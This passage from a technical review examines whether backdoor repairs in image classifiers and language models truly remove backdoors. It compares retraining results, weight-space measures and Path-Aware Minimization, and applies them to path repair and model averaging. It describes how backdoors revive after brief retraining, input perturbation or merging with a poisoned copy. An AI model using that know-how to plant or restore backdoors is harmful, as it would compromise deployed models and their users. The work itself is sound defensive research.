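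| Network | Before retraining | BadNet | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Repaired with the true trigger | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| FST | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
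| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |

Before retraining, attack success could not distinguish the FST networks from clean ones. After retraining, ANP networks regained about 82% attack success across all experiments, and FST networks about 85%. Exceptions included an ANP network with the Blended backdoor at a 1% poisoning rate, which reached only 0.8%, below the clean network's 2.8%.

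A defender cannot run this test on a suspect network, because it requires the trigger, and anyone who has the trigger can use it for the repair. The test is still useful for comparing repair methods, but it measures resistance to relearning, which is not quite the same as removal. Fine-tuning with the true trigger teaches the network to ignore that trigger, so the network might resist relearning the backdoor even if traces of it remained.

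An attacker who cannot retrain the network can sometimes revive the backdoor by changing only the inputs. Min and colleagues did this by adding small computed disturbances to triggered images, as did Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*.

Zhu, Liang and Wu also propose measuring removal inside the network. They find the neurons in the backdoored network that react most to the trigger, and measure how similar the responses of the corresponding neurons are in the repaired network. If S(A, B) is that similarity in one layer, with 1 for identical networks, their backdoor existence coefficient is:

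BEC = mean over layers of [ S(repaired, backdoored) − S(clean, backdoored) ] / [ 1 − S(clean, backdoored) ]

The coefficient is 0 for a clean network and 1 for the backdoored one. It stayed high after several defences that had brought attack success close to zero.

However, a low coefficient is not enough to show that a backdoor will not return after retraining. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a rescaled version of the coefficient on BadNets networks repaired by SAU and by their own method, BI-BAU. The scores were nearly the same, at 0.17 for SAU and 0.15 for BI-BAU, but retraining raised attack success to 96.9% after SAU and only 3.6% after BI-BAU. Different training runs may explain part of this gap.

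### Distance from the backdoored network

Min and colleagues explain the difference between the repairs geometrically. They take the straight line from the backdoored network W₀ to the repaired network W₁ and measure attack success at points along it:

W(t) = (1−t)W₀ + tW₁

The attack works on the backdoored network (t = 0) and fails on the repaired one (t = 1). With the ordinary repairs, attack success was above 20% at points below t = 0.5, where the backdoored network supplies more than half of the weight. These repairs seem to change the network only slightly more than is needed to make the trigger fail. With the true-trigger repair, attack success stayed at or below 2% until t fell below 0.2, where the backdoored network supplies over 80% of the weight. A few steps of retraining are therefore unlikely to restore the backdoor after a repair of this kind.

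The useful measure is therefore how far one can move back along this line before the attack works again. Total distance in weight space is a poor substitute because the random noise in Zhao and colleagues' tests moved networks a long way without removing the backdoor. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar point about unlearning, in which developers train a language model to forget certain material. It argues that, to resist relearning, the changes should be concentrated in the weights that matter for that material.

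Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, found a way to look at the relevant weights directly. They studied models that answer questions about pictures, and compared the main directions of a poisoned fine-tuning update with those of a clean one. Most directions nearly matched, but one was consistently more than 70 degrees away from the clean update. Deleting such directions reduced attack success to zero. They then measured how much of the update along these directions remained after a repair:

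r = ‖(update after repair) · D‖² / ‖(update before repair) · D‖²

Here D contains the directions that carry the backdoor, and the sums run over all layers. Clean fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, ANP and another pruning method all left r at 0.93 or more, while Yang and colleagues' repair, which deletes these directions, left it at 0.17 or less. Fine-Pruning left nearly all of the attack's component in the weights even though it cut BadNet's success from 99.4% to 0.6% on one captioning task.

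### Whether the repaired network is in another basin

Min and colleagues conclude that the backdoored and repaired networks lie in different loss basins. This seems to contradict Peng and colleagues, who say path repair fails because a fine-tuned copy lies in the same basin as the suspect network.

The two groups studied different repairs. Peng and colleagues' copy still had its backdoor, while Min and colleagues' repairs had already stopped the attack. Min and colleagues use "barrier" to mean the rise in triggered loss along the path to the repaired network, which any successful repair would produce.

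Whether the networks appear to share a basin also depends on the data used to test them. On clean images, Min and colleagues found almost no barrier between the backdoored network and the repaired ones, so on that measure they share a basin. The attack also failed everywhere along the lines joining the ordinary repairs to the true-trigger repair. All the repaired networks were apparently in one region where the trigger does not work, with the ordinary ones nearer its edge. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that some training choices in unlearning also lead to different basins.

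### Path-Aware Minimization

To move the repaired network further from that edge, Min and colleagues propose Path-Aware Minimization (PAM). The defender first uses BTI-DBF to reconstruct a likely trigger, then trains on clean images and on images with the reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels. Each training step updates the current network W as follows:

1. Find the direction back to the backdoored network: d = W₀ − W.
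2. Take a step of length ρ in that direction: W̃ = W + ρ·d/‖d‖.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at W̃, but use it to change W: W ← W − η·∇L(W̃), where η is the learning rate.

The network W̃ is closer to the backdoored network, so the trigger is more likely to work there and the gradient is larger. Training therefore continues to push W away from the backdoored network after the attack has stopped working at W. FT-SAM also computes its gradient at a shifted network, but it does not direct the shift toward the backdoored network. When Min and colleagues combined FT-SAM with the same reconstructed triggers, retraining still restored attack success to 92–100%.

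The next table gives PAM's results at a 5% poisoning rate, averaged over three or four attacks.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy before repair | Clean accuracy after PAM | Attack success after PAM | After retraining | True-trigger repair after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.6% | 92.7% | 2.24% | 4.55% | 2.22% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 92.4% | 1.23% | 4.97% | 3.25% |
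| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.8% | 75.6% | 0.21% | 0.95% | 0.50% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 73.1% | 68.2% | 1.56% | 7.48% | 0.88% |

This is far better than the ordinary repairs, but accuracy falls by about two points on CIFAR-10 and almost five on Tiny-ImageNet, where SSBA's attack success rate also returned to 14.3% after retraining.

On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues set ρ to 0.5 for two attacks and 0.9 for the other two. Because a defender would not know which attack to prepare for, Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a threshold such as 92%. The exact value may not matter much once ρ is large enough. For the Blended attack, attack success after retraining was 33.3% at ρ = 0.1, 10.1% at 0.3, 2.7% at 0.5 and 0.3% at 0.9, while clean accuracy after the repair fell from 94.0% to 92.0% over that range.

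PAM did much worse when other researchers, Zhu, Wei and colleagues, later tested it on ten attacks with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Mean attack success was 12.9% after the repair and 45.2% after retraining, and clean accuracy fell from 90.3% to 83.1%. The researchers attribute this to the reconstructed triggers, which are inaccurate when the backdoor uses much the same features as the ordinary task. That could explain the 82.5% for Refool, which hides its trigger in reflections.

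That explanation is less convincing for BadNets, which uses a simple patch as its trigger. Its attack success rate returned to 58.1% in the test by Zhu, Wei and colleagues, whereas Min and colleagues measured 3.9% or less on the same architecture and dataset. Both teams retrained with five poisoned images. But Zhu, Wei and colleagues describe adding clean images equal to 0.02% of the training set, which would be ten images, compared with about a thousand in the original test. If 0.02% is not a typo for 2%, a third of their retraining images were poisoned. However, they report that clean networks resisted the same retraining, so a harsher test may not be the whole explanation.

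Even repair with the true trigger did not always last. After retraining, attack success averaged 10.0% in their experiments but reached 70.8% for the Refool attack. Either some of the Refool backdoor had survived the repair, or networks learn its trigger unusually fast.

### What this suggests for path repair and averaging

Min et al. tested neither path repair nor averaging. Zhao et al., Peng et al. and Arora et al. judged their repairs by attack success and clean accuracy, and there seem to be no published retraining tests of networks repaired by these methods. Chen et al. showed that later merging or fine-tuning can activate a dormant backdoor, but they had deliberately made that backdoor dormant. The discussion below is therefore inference.

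For path repair, the curve itself gives a good idea of what the straight-line measurement would show. The halfway point on the line from the suspect network w₁ to the repaired network at t = 0.1 is:

w₁ + 0.05(w₂ − w₁) + 0.09δ

The network on the curve at t = 0.05 is:

φ(0.05) = w₁ + 0.05(w₂ − w₁) + 0.095δ

These networks are almost the same, so attack success on the curve at t = 0.05 should be close to the halfway measurement. Similarly, t = 0.02 corresponds to the point where 80% of the weight comes from the suspect network. To match the true-trigger repair, path repair would have to stop the attack by about t = 0.02.

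Against the ordinary attack, Zhao and colleagues kept the network at t = 0.1, the very start of the safe stretch. Their path-aware experiment is more worrying. The safe stretch began at about t = 0.25, and they kept the network at t = 0.27. Moving less than a tenth of the way back towards the suspect network would have taken it out of the safe stretch, which suggests a thinner margin than the ordinary repairs had in Min and colleagues' tests.

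A point further along the curve would probably resist retraining better. Moving from t = 0.2 to t = 0.4 looked like a poor tradeoff in Zhao and colleagues' ResNet experiments, but it may have increased this resistance, which attack success does not measure.

An average also does poorly on the straight line. In a six-model average with one poisoned member, the backdoor's share is 1/6. Halfway back to the suspect model, it is:

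(1 + 1/6)/2 = 7/12

In the BERT merges, attack success averaged 51.3% when the backdoor's share was one half, so the attack would probably succeed more often than not at this halfway point. A user would create this model by merging the repaired average equally with another copy of the poisoned model.

Averaging looks better on Yang and colleagues' measure, r. If the clean partners have no component along the directions that carry the backdoor, a six-model average keeps one sixth of the update there, so r is 1/36, or about 0.03, well below the 0.93 that ordinary repairs left in their tests. With one partner, r would be 0.25. Path repair at t = 0.1 would leave r at about 0.81, apart from whatever δ removes, even if the second endpoint had no backdoor.

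The two measures therefore give conflicting results for averaged models, and only retraining would show which one predicts the backdoor's return. Researchers who made the trigger themselves could run this experiment quickly, since it takes five epochs on about a thousand images. For path repair, anyone who still has a trained curve could measure attack success at t = 0.02 and t = 0.05 without further training.
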